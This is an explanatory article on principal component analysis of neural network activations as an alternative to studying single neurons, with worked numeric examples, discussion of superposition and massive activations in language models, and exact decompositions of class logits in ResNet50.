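# Principal component analysis of neural activations as an alternative to single-neuron analysis

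## Neurons, directions and class logits

Principal component analysis (PCA) of neural activations is a method for studying neural networks. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, one per neuron. PCA takes many such lists and finds the weighted mixes of neurons along which they vary most. Researchers can then study what each mix responds to, instead of following the more common practice of studying each neuron separately. The method is older than modern deep learning. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network to trace how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count this among the early attempts to find out what networks learn.

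Most direct comparisons of principal components with single neurons concern image classifiers, and the basic ideas are easiest to see in one.

### From an image to a class score

ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, receives a photograph of a hummingbird as a grid of pixel values, which its layers transform one after another. A network of this family has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some 10 billion operations to classify a single image, as Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of interpretability research. Nobody can follow that many operations, but there are far fewer layers, and one can study the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.

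Most of ResNet50's layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A convolutional layer outputs a grid with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. Researchers usually treat each channel as one neuron, so the numbers from all channels at one position form an activation vector. Near the end, the network averages each channel over the grid, leaving one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. This vector is the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

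What remains is a linear map. For every class the network has learned 2,048 weights, one per neuron, and a constant called the bias. It multiplies each neuron's value by the weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the values of the neurons, and the weights w and the bias b belong to one class, such as "hummingbird". The result is the logit of that class. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers usually train such classifiers, has 1,000 classes, so each photograph gets 1,000 logits. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

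Because the logit is a sum, it splits exactly into parts. If a neuron has the value 2 on this photograph and its weight for "hummingbird" is 0.5, it adds 1 to the logit. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) start from this sum to search for misleading cues in ImageNet classifiers. In one of their examples, a bird feeder can be enough to make a classifier answer "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture. The split is less simple for earlier layers, because nonlinear steps lie between them and the logits.

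### A neuron as one axis among many

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and an image gives them the values 3 and 4. The image is then the point (3, 4) on a graph with the first neuron on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. This plane is the layer's activation space, and every image the network could receive has a point in it. With 2,048 neurons the space has 2,048 axes and is impossible to picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

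A direction in this space is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, or equivalently a fixed weighted mix of neurons. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) takes 0.6 of the first neuron and 0.8 of the second. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction is how far the vector reaches along it, and equals the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the image above, the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The projection onto (1, 0) is 3, the value of the first neuron, so reading off a neuron is a special case of reading off a direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms this way.

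The sheet can also have other axes. The arrow (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), and the image's projection onto it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. With these two arrows as axes, the image's coordinates are therefore 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 4. Suppose a class has weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −1, so that its logit is 3 + 8 − 1 = 10. On the turned axes, its weights are 2.2 and −0.4, and the logit is 11 + 0 − 1 = 10. Two neurons contribute to the logit in the first description, but only one direction contributes in the second. Both descriptions are exact, so a preference for one has to rest on something other than the arithmetic of the logit.

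### Why the neuron may be the wrong unit

A neuron is a convenient unit of explanation if it responds to one recognisable thing, and some neurons do. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that detect curves of a particular orientation. Their seven kinds of evidence include artificial images optimised to excite the neurons and a version of the detector whose weights they set by hand.

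The same network contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it probably isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a serious obstacle to following a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

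Researchers often label a neuron by looking only at the inputs that excite it most, which can miss much of what it responds to. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a related pattern in Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. Judged by their strongest activations alone, its neurons were about as coherent as features from a separate network trained to produce them, but they were noticeably less coherent than those features across the whole range of activations.

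The opposite problem is a concept without a neuron of its own. One fairly late layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone who examines that layer one neuron at a time will find dog detectors that also respond to cars, and will have to read several neurons together to find the car signal. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, argue more generally that neurons rarely fire in isolation, so a single neuron's preferred input can be misleading. They made an early attempt to find better directions automatically, and PCA was among the methods they tried.

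The leading explanation for why a network would mix cars with dogs when it already had a clean detector is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though researchers have not settled on an exact definition. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to store extra features, with some interference between them. The interference causes few problems when the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs.

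In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them using a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as PCA might. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

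Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also causes interference of about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two arrows. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the false readings of 0.31 remain unless the network filters them out by other means.

Principal components are orthogonal, so a layer cannot have more of them than it has neurons. Neurons could be polysemantic only because the network's features, though orthogonal to each other, are not aligned with the neuron axes. In that case, a rotation of the axes would give every feature its own direction, and PCA might find that rotation or come close to it. But no set of orthogonal directions can do this if the features outnumber the neurons, so having too many features is as much a problem for PCA as for single-neuron analysis.

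It is not known how far real networks are in one situation or the other. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) measured superposition indirectly in image classifiers in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They extracted a set of directions from ResNet50 and from VGG16, an older classifier, and scored how close each direction lay to a single neuron axis. The ResNet50 directions lay further away, which they take as a sign of greater superposition. But the score only measures how many neurons a direction mixes, so it would also be lower if the features were rotated away from the neuron axes without any superposition.

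### What speaks for the neuron axes

In some parts of a network, the neuron axes are arbitrary. For example, if we multiply all the word vectors in a language model by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that take them as input, the model behaves exactly as before, with completely different axes.

This does not work for a layer with a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the two-neuron layer computes 3 and −4 before its ReLU, which turns them into 3 and 0. On the turned axes from the earlier example, the same starting point has coordinates −1.4 and 4.8. A ReLU applied to those would give 0 and 4.8, which is the point (3.84, −2.88) on the original axes. Because the result depends on the axes, the neurons' axes are special to the computation, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to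 line up with neurons during training, but does not guarantee that they will.

In the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a ReLU acts on each channel just before the averaging step, so the neuron axes affect how the network forms the final vector. But the map then applied to this vector is linear, so it could be expressed equally well in any other set of axes.

Recent work on language models has strengthened the case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. They compared the neurons inside a layer, where the nonlinearity acts, with the coordinates of the layer's output after a further linear map. The sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons came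 close to reproducing the behaviour in full, and neurons did about as well as learned features. The researchers hypothesize that neurons do better than output coordinates because they form a privileged basis, which fits the comparison. The result concerns how few units a behaviour needs, and a neuron that is necessary for verb agreement can still respond to many other things.

### The alternatives and how to judge them

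Principal components are directions computed from the activations alone, without labels. The first is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

To train a probe, a researcher labels inputs by whether they contain some concept, such as stripes, and fits a simple model that separates the activation vectors of the two groups. If the model is linear, its weights define a direction. A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but the network may not use it.

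A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. It often contains more directions than there are neurons. Researchers usually obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active directions. The directions need not be orthogonal, so a dictionary can in principle list features that are in superposition.

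Gilpin and colleagues set out two standards for explanations, and both apply to the choice between these units. Completeness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does, and a more complete explanation lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. Interpretability is how well people understand the explanation, which must be simple enough to follow and use terms that are meaningful to them. The two standards conflict, since a printout of every weight in ResNet50 would be perfectly complete but nobody could understand it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want methods to be evaluated across the whole range from simple to detailed explanations. They also cite a warning that human judges favour simple descriptions, so human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive.

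All 2,048 neurons in a layer together reproduce every activation vector exactly, and so do any 2,048 directions at right angles to one another. The two sets differ in completeness only when some directions are left out, for example because a person has time to look at only ten or fifty. Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared such subsets for AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). They judged completeness by the share of the activations' variance that the leading directions capture and by the accuracy the network loses without them, and interpretability by a study with 22 participants. They concluded that AlexNet's most important principal components are more complete and more interpretable than its most important neurons.

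## Computing principal components from a layer's activations

Karl Pearson, in 1901, and Harold Hotelling, in 1933, developed PCA as a general method for data with many variables. It replaces the original variables with new, uncorrelated ones (Jolliffe and Cadima, *Principal component analysis*, 2016). For a layer of a network, the original variables are the neurons, and the new ones are the scores on the components.

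### The procedure, with five images

This example uses a layer with two neurons and its activation vectors for five images, A to E. The table lists the vectors and the results of the steps explained below it.

| Image | Activation vector | Minus the mean | Score on v₁ | Score on v₂ | Rebuilt from v₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (22, 17) | (10, 5) | 10 | 5 | (18, 20) |
| B | (14, 23) | (2, 11) | 10 | −5 | (18, 20) |
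| C | (12, 12) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (12, 12) |
| D | (10, 1) | (−2, −11) | −10 | 5 | (6, 4) |
| E | (2, 7) | (−10, −5) | −10 | −5 | (6, 4) |

We begin by averaging the n activation vectors and subtracting the average from each of them, which is called centring:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here the mean μ is (12, 12), so image A moves from (22, 17) to (10, 5).

Next we compute the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per neuron:

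C = [(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − μ)(xₙ − μ)ᵀ] / (n − 1)

To get the covariance matrix entry for a pair of neurons, we multiply their centred values for each image, add up the products and divide by n − 1. The entry is positive if the two neurons are usually above their means on the same images. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons. In the example, the variances are 52 and 73, and the covariance is (50 + 22 + 0 + 22 + 50) / 4 = 36.

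The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, meaning the directions that multiplication by C stretches without turning:

Cvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ

Multiplying C by (0.6, 0.8) gives (60, 80), which points the same way and is 100 times as long. Multiplying it by (0.8, −0.6) gives (20, −15), which is 25 times as long. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the activations along that direction. We order the eigenvectors from largest eigenvalue to smallest, so v₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ is (0.8, −0.6). The total variance is 100 + 25 = 125, which equals the sum of the two neurons' variances, 52 + 73. The first component therefore explains 100/125, or 80%, of the total variance.

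The score of an input on a component is the projection of its centred vector onto that component:

sⱼ = vⱼᵀ(x − μ)

Image A has a score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 on the first component and 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 on the second. To rebuild an activation vector from its first k components, we go back the other way:

x̂ = μ + s₁v₁ + … + sₖvₖ

With only the first component, the reconstruction of image A is (12, 12) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (18, 20). Image B has the same reconstruction, because A and B differ only along the second component. With both components, the reconstruction of every vector is exact. Dey and colleagues used reconstruction to find out what a component responds to. They picked points between the lowest and highest observed scores, turned each point back into an activation vector and optimised an image to reproduce that vector.

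Many programs use the singular value decomposition instead of computing the covariance matrix. They stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix X and factor it as X = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S holds the singular values σ on its diagonal. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) shows that the columns of V are the principal components because they are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which is n − 1 times the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix's eigenvalues are therefore λⱼ = σⱼ²/(n − 1). In the example, the singular values are 20 and 10, so the eigenvalues are again 400/4 = 100 and 100/4 = 25.

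For the penultimate layer of ResNet50, C has 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million entries. An ordinary computer can find its eigenvectors in seconds, so running the network on the images takes most of the time.

### What PCA guarantees

*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) states that, for any number k, the first k principal components span a subspace that keeps at least as much variance as any other k-dimensional subspace.

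Any unit vector v is a weighted sum of the eigenvectors, with coefficients c₁, c₂, … whose squares add up to 1. The variance along v is λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one. For k perpendicular directions, the total variance is also a weighted sum of the eigenvalues, but the weights add up to k and none can exceed 1. The total is therefore largest when the k largest eigenvalues each have weight 1, as they do for the first k components.

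In the example, the best single neuron keeps 73/125 of the variance, or 58%, while the first component keeps 80%. The same components also give the smallest average squared error when we rebuild the vectors from them, because the variance kept and the average squared error always add up to the total variance. For image A, the squared length of the centred vector is 125. The first component accounts for 100 of this, and the squared error of the rebuilt point is the remaining 25.

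This guarantee applies only to the sampled inputs, in the form used in the calculation. It also covers only variance, and a high-variance direction may have little effect on the network's output.

### Choices that change the components

PCA on the same layer can produce different components depending on the inputs used to collect the activations. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that language models can adopt, computed one activation vector per role and ran PCA on 377 to 463 such vectors, depending on the model. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance among roles. But on 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses, which the role vectors largely leave out.

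Researchers sometimes leave out such variation on purpose. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a language model played a 16-round game with four choices per round. The researchers expected PCA on the raw activations to mix variance from different games with the round-by-round structure that interested them, so they averaged the activations over games for each combination of round and choice. This left 64 vectors per analysis. Averaging also removes the variation within each group, so the explained variance describes the averages, and little can be inferred from it about single games. PCA on 64 vectors yields at most 63 components, even though this layer has 2,880 neurons, because n centred vectors can vary along at most n − 1 directions.

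In a convolutional layer, one must also choose which image positions to use. Dey and colleagues ran about a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and took one random position from each, because always taking the central position would have favoured whatever usually appears in the middle of photographs. They also stayed one position away from the border, where the edge of the image distorts the activations. A million images were enough, and they thought far fewer would probably have sufficed. ResNet50's penultimate layer requires no choice of position, because the network has already averaged over positions.

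With a language model, the corresponding choice is which tokens (words or pieces of words) to use. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the final token of each sentence, whose activation vector can reflect everything before it. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses a million token positions sampled at random, which represent typical tokens in running text.

PCA's results also depend on whether one records the neurons before or after the nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron has the values −8, −4, 0 and 4 on four images before a ReLU, with a variance of about 27. After the ReLU, the values are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the variance is 4. Before the ReLU, a component can capture differences among negative values that the next layer never receives. After it, PCA uses the values that the next layer receives, but none of them is negative, so the points lie in one corner of activation space and linear directions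 fit them less naturally. Dey, Taylor and colleagues used the values before the nonlinearity in their later comparison on AlexNet. For a study of class logits in ResNet50, the averaged values after the ReLU are the natural choice because the final linear map multiplies them.

PCA can be run on all classes together or on one class at a time. When classes are pooled, the covariance of the activations combines differences between class averages with differences among images of the same class. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the leading components may largely separate broad groups such as animals and vehicles. PCA on hummingbird photographs alone shows how those photographs differ from each other, for instance in their backgrounds. Class-wise neural PCA also analyses one class at a time, but first multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight for that class. Using one class leaves a smaller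 sample. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 neurons in the layer, so at least 749 directions have no variance in the sample.

Without centring, the first direction mostly points from the origin to the mean. In the five-image example, it is about (0.69, 0.72), and the mean lies along (0.71, 0.71). The first direction accounts for 95% of the total squared length, but only because both neurons have positive values on average.

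Standardising means centring each neuron's values and then dividing them by their standard deviation, so that every neuron has a variance of 1. *PCA Tutorial Part 2 Morphometric Example* illustrates the choice of whether to standardise with measurements of students' hands and heights. The measurements share the same units, which is a reason not to standardise, but height varies so much more than the others that it could dominate the result. Neurons in one layer are also on a roughly common scale, and their differences in variance may reflect how much the network uses them. Standardising removes those differences and gives a nearly inactive neuron as much influence as a very active one. There is a stronger reason to rescale when combining layers. *PRISM* (2026) fits a single PCA to activations from all layers of a language model, after centring each layer and dividing it by one number, its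 typical size. This keeps layers with large values from dominating but preserves the proportions among neurons within each layer.

There is no generally correct number of components to keep. PRISM keeps 128, and *Steering the Language Axis* keeps 150 and then looks for the component that best separates two languages. A common alternative is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance, such as 70%. How many that takes depends on the data. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), the first component of a language model's last-token activations explained less than 7% of the variance, and the first ten together explained less than 30%. Adding more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged, which is not true of most sparse dictionaries.

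### Signs, ties and stability

If v is a principal component, so is −v, because both are eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. The choice of sign is therefore arbitrary. Flipping the component also flips its scores, so any activation rebuilt from them stays the same. But "high scores mean green backgrounds" can become "low scores mean green backgrounds" when someone repeats the analysis with different software. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008) warn in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* that this can significantly affect the conclusions people draw.

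One proposal is to choose a principal component's sign so that the vector points the way most of the data vectors point. The software library scikit-learn uses a simpler rule, according to its documentation of *Truncated SVD*, and makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive. If the data are labeled, the sign can be matched to the labels. In *Steering the Language Axis*, for example, a positive score always corresponds to the target language.

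Equal eigenvalues cause a more serious ambiguity. If two components both have an eigenvalue of 25, the variance is also 25 along every direction in the plane they span, so any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane is an equally valid choice of components. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties have almost the same effect, because small random differences in the sample can change which directions PCA returns.

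Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound on the error. Let C be the true covariance matrix, over all the inputs one could have sampled, and Ĉ the estimate from the sample. The angle θ between a true component and its estimate satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / gap

where ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest factor by which the difference of the two matrices can stretch a vector, and the gap is the distance from the component's true eigenvalue to the nearest other one. With eigenvalues of 100 and 25 and an estimation error of 5, the sine is at most 10/75, and the first component is off by no more than about 8 degrees. With eigenvalues of 100 and 90, the bound is 10/10 = 1, which permits any angle up to 90 degrees. Eigenvalues usually crowd together further down the list, so the later components are generally the least trustworthy.

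The true covariance matrix is unknown, but one can check stability by splitting the inputs at random into two halves and running PCA on each. The cosine of the angle between matching components, ignoring its sign, should be close to 1. If it isn't, the components may have swapped places or rotated among themselves, so it makes sense to compare whole sets of components using principal angles. Yu and colleagues define the cosines of these angles as the singular values of V̂ᵀV, where the columns of V and V̂ are the two sets of components. If a pair of tied components comes out rotated by 45 degrees within their plane in the second half, the matching cosines are only 0.71, but both principal angles are zero. The plane is then stable but its axes are not, so one should interpret the plane as a whole. With language models, it is best to keep all tokens from one document in the same half, since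 neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as independent evidence.

### When a few large activations take over

PCA works with squared distances, so a single extreme vector can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. This happens routinely in transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activation values in large language models are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 values in one layer. At most four of them were extreme, and the largest reached about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. They appeared on two fixed neurons, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Some models have no values that meet this criterion,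 according to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), so one has to check each model.

The values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues fixed them at their averages, the model performed as well as before, although setting them to zero ruined its performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the vectors containing them also keep nearly the same direction across inputs and subsequent layers. One component can therefore capture almost all of the variance they cause.

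Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that this must happen if one token's vector is long enough. Let M be the squared length of that vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Without centring, the largest singular value satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the long one. Take a text of 128 tokens, of which one has a vector of length 100 and the others have length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 127, so even with α = 0 the first direction accounts for at least 98.7% of the total. Centring barely helps, because one token in 128 pulls the mean less than 1% of the way towards itself. The researchers also tested the cause directly. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the contribution that makes the first token's vector grow, and the activations no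 longer collapsed onto a single direction.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten language models and found that the first component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In the small model Pythia-160M, its share was 5% at the input, 93% at layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the network, the share stayed near 4% to 5% throughout, so the model acquires the pattern in training. The dominant component also carries little information about ordinary text. In GPT-2, scores on this component predicted none of the variation in token frequency, while the rest of the activation vector predicted 94% of it.

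Vision transformers can have the same problem. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, Delisle and Tan found that the first component accounted for 96% of the variance among image patches. In a version with register tokens, which are extra slots where the network can store intermediate results, it accounted for about 4%.

An obvious remedy is to leave out the tokens responsible. This table gives the first component's share of the variance, in per cent, before and after Delisle and Tan did so:

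| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but has almost no effect in Pythia and Qwen, where massive activations also occur at other positions. In Llama, it works only if the text begins with the model's special start token. Without that token, the share was still 91% with the first position dropped.

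Filtering by length removes outliers without needing to know where they are. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan dropped every vector more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens and cut the first component's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The result depends on the cutoff. At layer 30, a limit of twenty times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%, while a limit of ten times reduced it to 8%. Components fitted after filtering describe ordinary tokens and probably won't reconstruct the extreme ones.

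Another option is to scale every vector to length 1 before PCA, which keeps all tokens but stops any of them from dominating because its vector is long. Liu and Han do this before centring, to prepare the data for independent component analysis. On a million GPT-2 activations, the scaling raised the number of layers on which their algorithm fully converged from 2 to 8 out of 12.

Scaling also helps when there are no isolated outliers to drop. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, recorded Gemma 3 4B's activations at the final token of 85 prompts about contradictions and paradoxes. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, but its scores had a correlation of 0.99995 with the lengths of the activation vectors. After Lee scaled each vector to length 1, the first component explained only 26.1%. The correlation takes one line of code to compute and is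 worth checking before interpreting a dominant component, which could otherwise be mistaken for the model's main distinction among the prompts. However, scaling discards length, which can carry information. In ResNet50's penultimate layer, doubling an activation vector doubles every class logit apart from the bias, so components of scaled vectors no longer add up to the original logits.

The simplest remedy is to set the first component aside and start with the second. The later components do not change, since they are already at right angles to the first, but their explained variance needs to be recalculated as a share of the variance outside the first component. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the first component explains 93.3% of the total variance. The second explains only 0.7% of the total, but about 11% of the remainder.

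## How much each component adds to a class logit

A component can explain much of a layer's variance but have no effect on a given class's logit. We can calculate each component's effect exactly in the penultimate layer, because the map from its activations to the class logits is linear. The calculation differs between ordinary principal components and the class-wise neural PCA of Neuhaus and colleagues.

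### Ordinary components

Let x be an image and φ(x) its activation vector in the penultimate layer. For one class, let w be the vector of weights and b the bias, so that the logit is f(x) = wᵀφ(x) + b. PCA on a set of activation vectors gives a mean μ and components u₁, u₂ and so on. If we keep all of them, the reconstruction from the previous section is exact:

φ(x) = μ + s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …, where sⱼ = uⱼᵀ(φ(x) − μ)

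Putting this into the formula for the logit gives

f(x) = b + wᵀμ + (wᵀu₁)s₁ + (wᵀu₂)s₂ + …

The term b + wᵀμ is the logit of the average activation vector and is the same for every image. Each of the other terms is one component's contribution, the image's score sⱼ multiplied by wᵀuⱼ. The score does not depend on the class, and wᵀuⱼ does not depend on the image. If a component is perpendicular to w, wᵀuⱼ is zero and the component adds nothing to the class logit, however much variance it explains.

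The same PCA therefore works for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and only the numbers wᵀuⱼ change from class to class. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses these numbers to compare how classifiers for different tasks use the same activations. The method keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance, with a minimum of 50, and rewrites each class's weights in those coordinates. Dropping the remaining components excludes directions along which the data hardly vary, where similar weights would mean little.

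Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a class has weights w = (2, 1) and a bias of zero. Four images of the class, P to S, have the activation vectors in the table below. Their mean is (2, 4), so the constant part of the logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The components are roughly u₁ = (0.33, 0.94), which accounts for 88% of the variance, and u₂ = (0.94, −0.33), which accounts for 12%. The dot products of the class weights with the components are wᵀu₁ ≈ 1.61 and wᵀu₂ ≈ 1.56.

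| Image | Activation vector | Score on u₁ | Score on u₂ | Contribution of u₁ | Contribution of u₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 6) | 2.22 | 0.28 | 3.56 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Q | (1, 2) | −2.22 | −0.28 | −3.56 | −0.44 | 4 |
| R | (2.5, 3) | −0.78 | 0.80 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 8 |
| S | (1.5, 5) | 0.78 | −0.80 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 8 |

Images R and S both have a logit of 8, the same as the average vector. For R, u₁ lowers the logit by 1.25 and u₂ raises it by 1.25. Someone who reads only these two numbers might conclude that R has one property that is evidence against the class and another that is evidence for it, although R's differences from the average have no net effect on the logit.

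### Weighting the neurons first

The class-wise version begins by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight for the class:

ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of ψ(x) is one neuron's contribution to the logit, so the logit is the sum of the entries plus the bias b. In vector form, f(x) = **1**ᵀψ(x) + b, where **1** is a vector of ones.

Neuhaus and colleagues run PCA on ψ(x) over the training images of that class alone. Call the mean ψ̄ and the components v₁, v₂ and so on. The centred vector is again the sum of its parts along the components:

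ψ(x) − ψ̄ = (v₁ᵀ(ψ(x) − ψ̄))v₁ + (v₂ᵀ(ψ(x) − ψ̄))v₂ + …

Adding up the entries on both sides turns the left side into f(x) − b − **1**ᵀψ̄. On the right, each component leaves one number, which is its contribution α:

αⱼ(x) = (**1**ᵀvⱼ) × vⱼᵀ(ψ(x) − ψ̄)

f(x) = b + **1**ᵀψ̄ + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

The factor **1**ᵀvⱼ is the sum of the component's entries. With 2,048 neurons, its absolute value ranges from 0 to about 45, the square root of 2,048. It reaches 45 only if all the entries are equal. It is zero if the positive and negative entries cancel, in which case some neurons add more to the logit while others add less by the same total amount.

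Flipping the sign of vⱼ changes the sign of both factors, so αⱼ stays the same. The arbitrary sign makes scores awkward to interpret, but it doesn't affect which images have the largest contribution, so the result is the same in every software package. The same is true of the ordinary contributions (wᵀuⱼ)sⱼ. The ranking is less reliable for components whose factor is close to zero, because a slightly different sample of images could change the factor's sign and reverse the ranking.

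In the example, weighting the neurons gives these results:

| Image | Weighted vector | Minus the mean | Score on v₁ | Score on v₂ | Contribution of v₁ | Contribution of v₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 6) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Q | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| R | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| S | (3, 5) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

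The mean is (4, 4), so the constant is again 8. The components are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with 80% of the variance, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with 20%. The entries of v₂ add up to zero, so it adds nothing to any image's logit for this class, even though R and S lie at opposite ends of v₂ and may look quite different from each other. Their contributions are now both zero, whereas ordinary PCA gave −1.25 and 1.25.

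The clean result depends partly on the example's numbers, which give the weighted neurons equal variances. With other numbers, class-wise contributions can cancel too. The weighting guarantees that PCA measures variance in units of the logit, so a neuron with a weight of zero drops out, and a very active neuron with a tiny weight has little influence on the components. The leading components summarize the neurons' separate contributions with the least squared error, but they may not be the best summary of the sum of those contributions, which determines the logit.

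Both kinds of component do have an advantage over neurons when it comes to explaining why some images of a class get higher logits than others. The scores on different components are uncorrelated over the images used for PCA, so the variances of the contributions add up to the variance of the logit:

variance of f = λ₁(**1**ᵀv₁)² + λ₂(**1**ᵀv₂)² + …

The four logits 12, 4, 8 and 8 have a variance of 10.7. The class-wise components have eigenvalues of 5.33 and 1.33 and squared factors of 2 and 0, so v₁ accounts for all 10.7. The second component, v₂, explains 20% of the variance of the weighted activations but none of the variance of the logit. The ordinary components, whose factor is wᵀuⱼ, account for 9.5 and 1.2. The two neurons' contributions have variances of 3.3 each. The remaining 4 comes from their covariance, since the neurons tend to rise and fall together, and it can't be assigned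 to either neuron alone.

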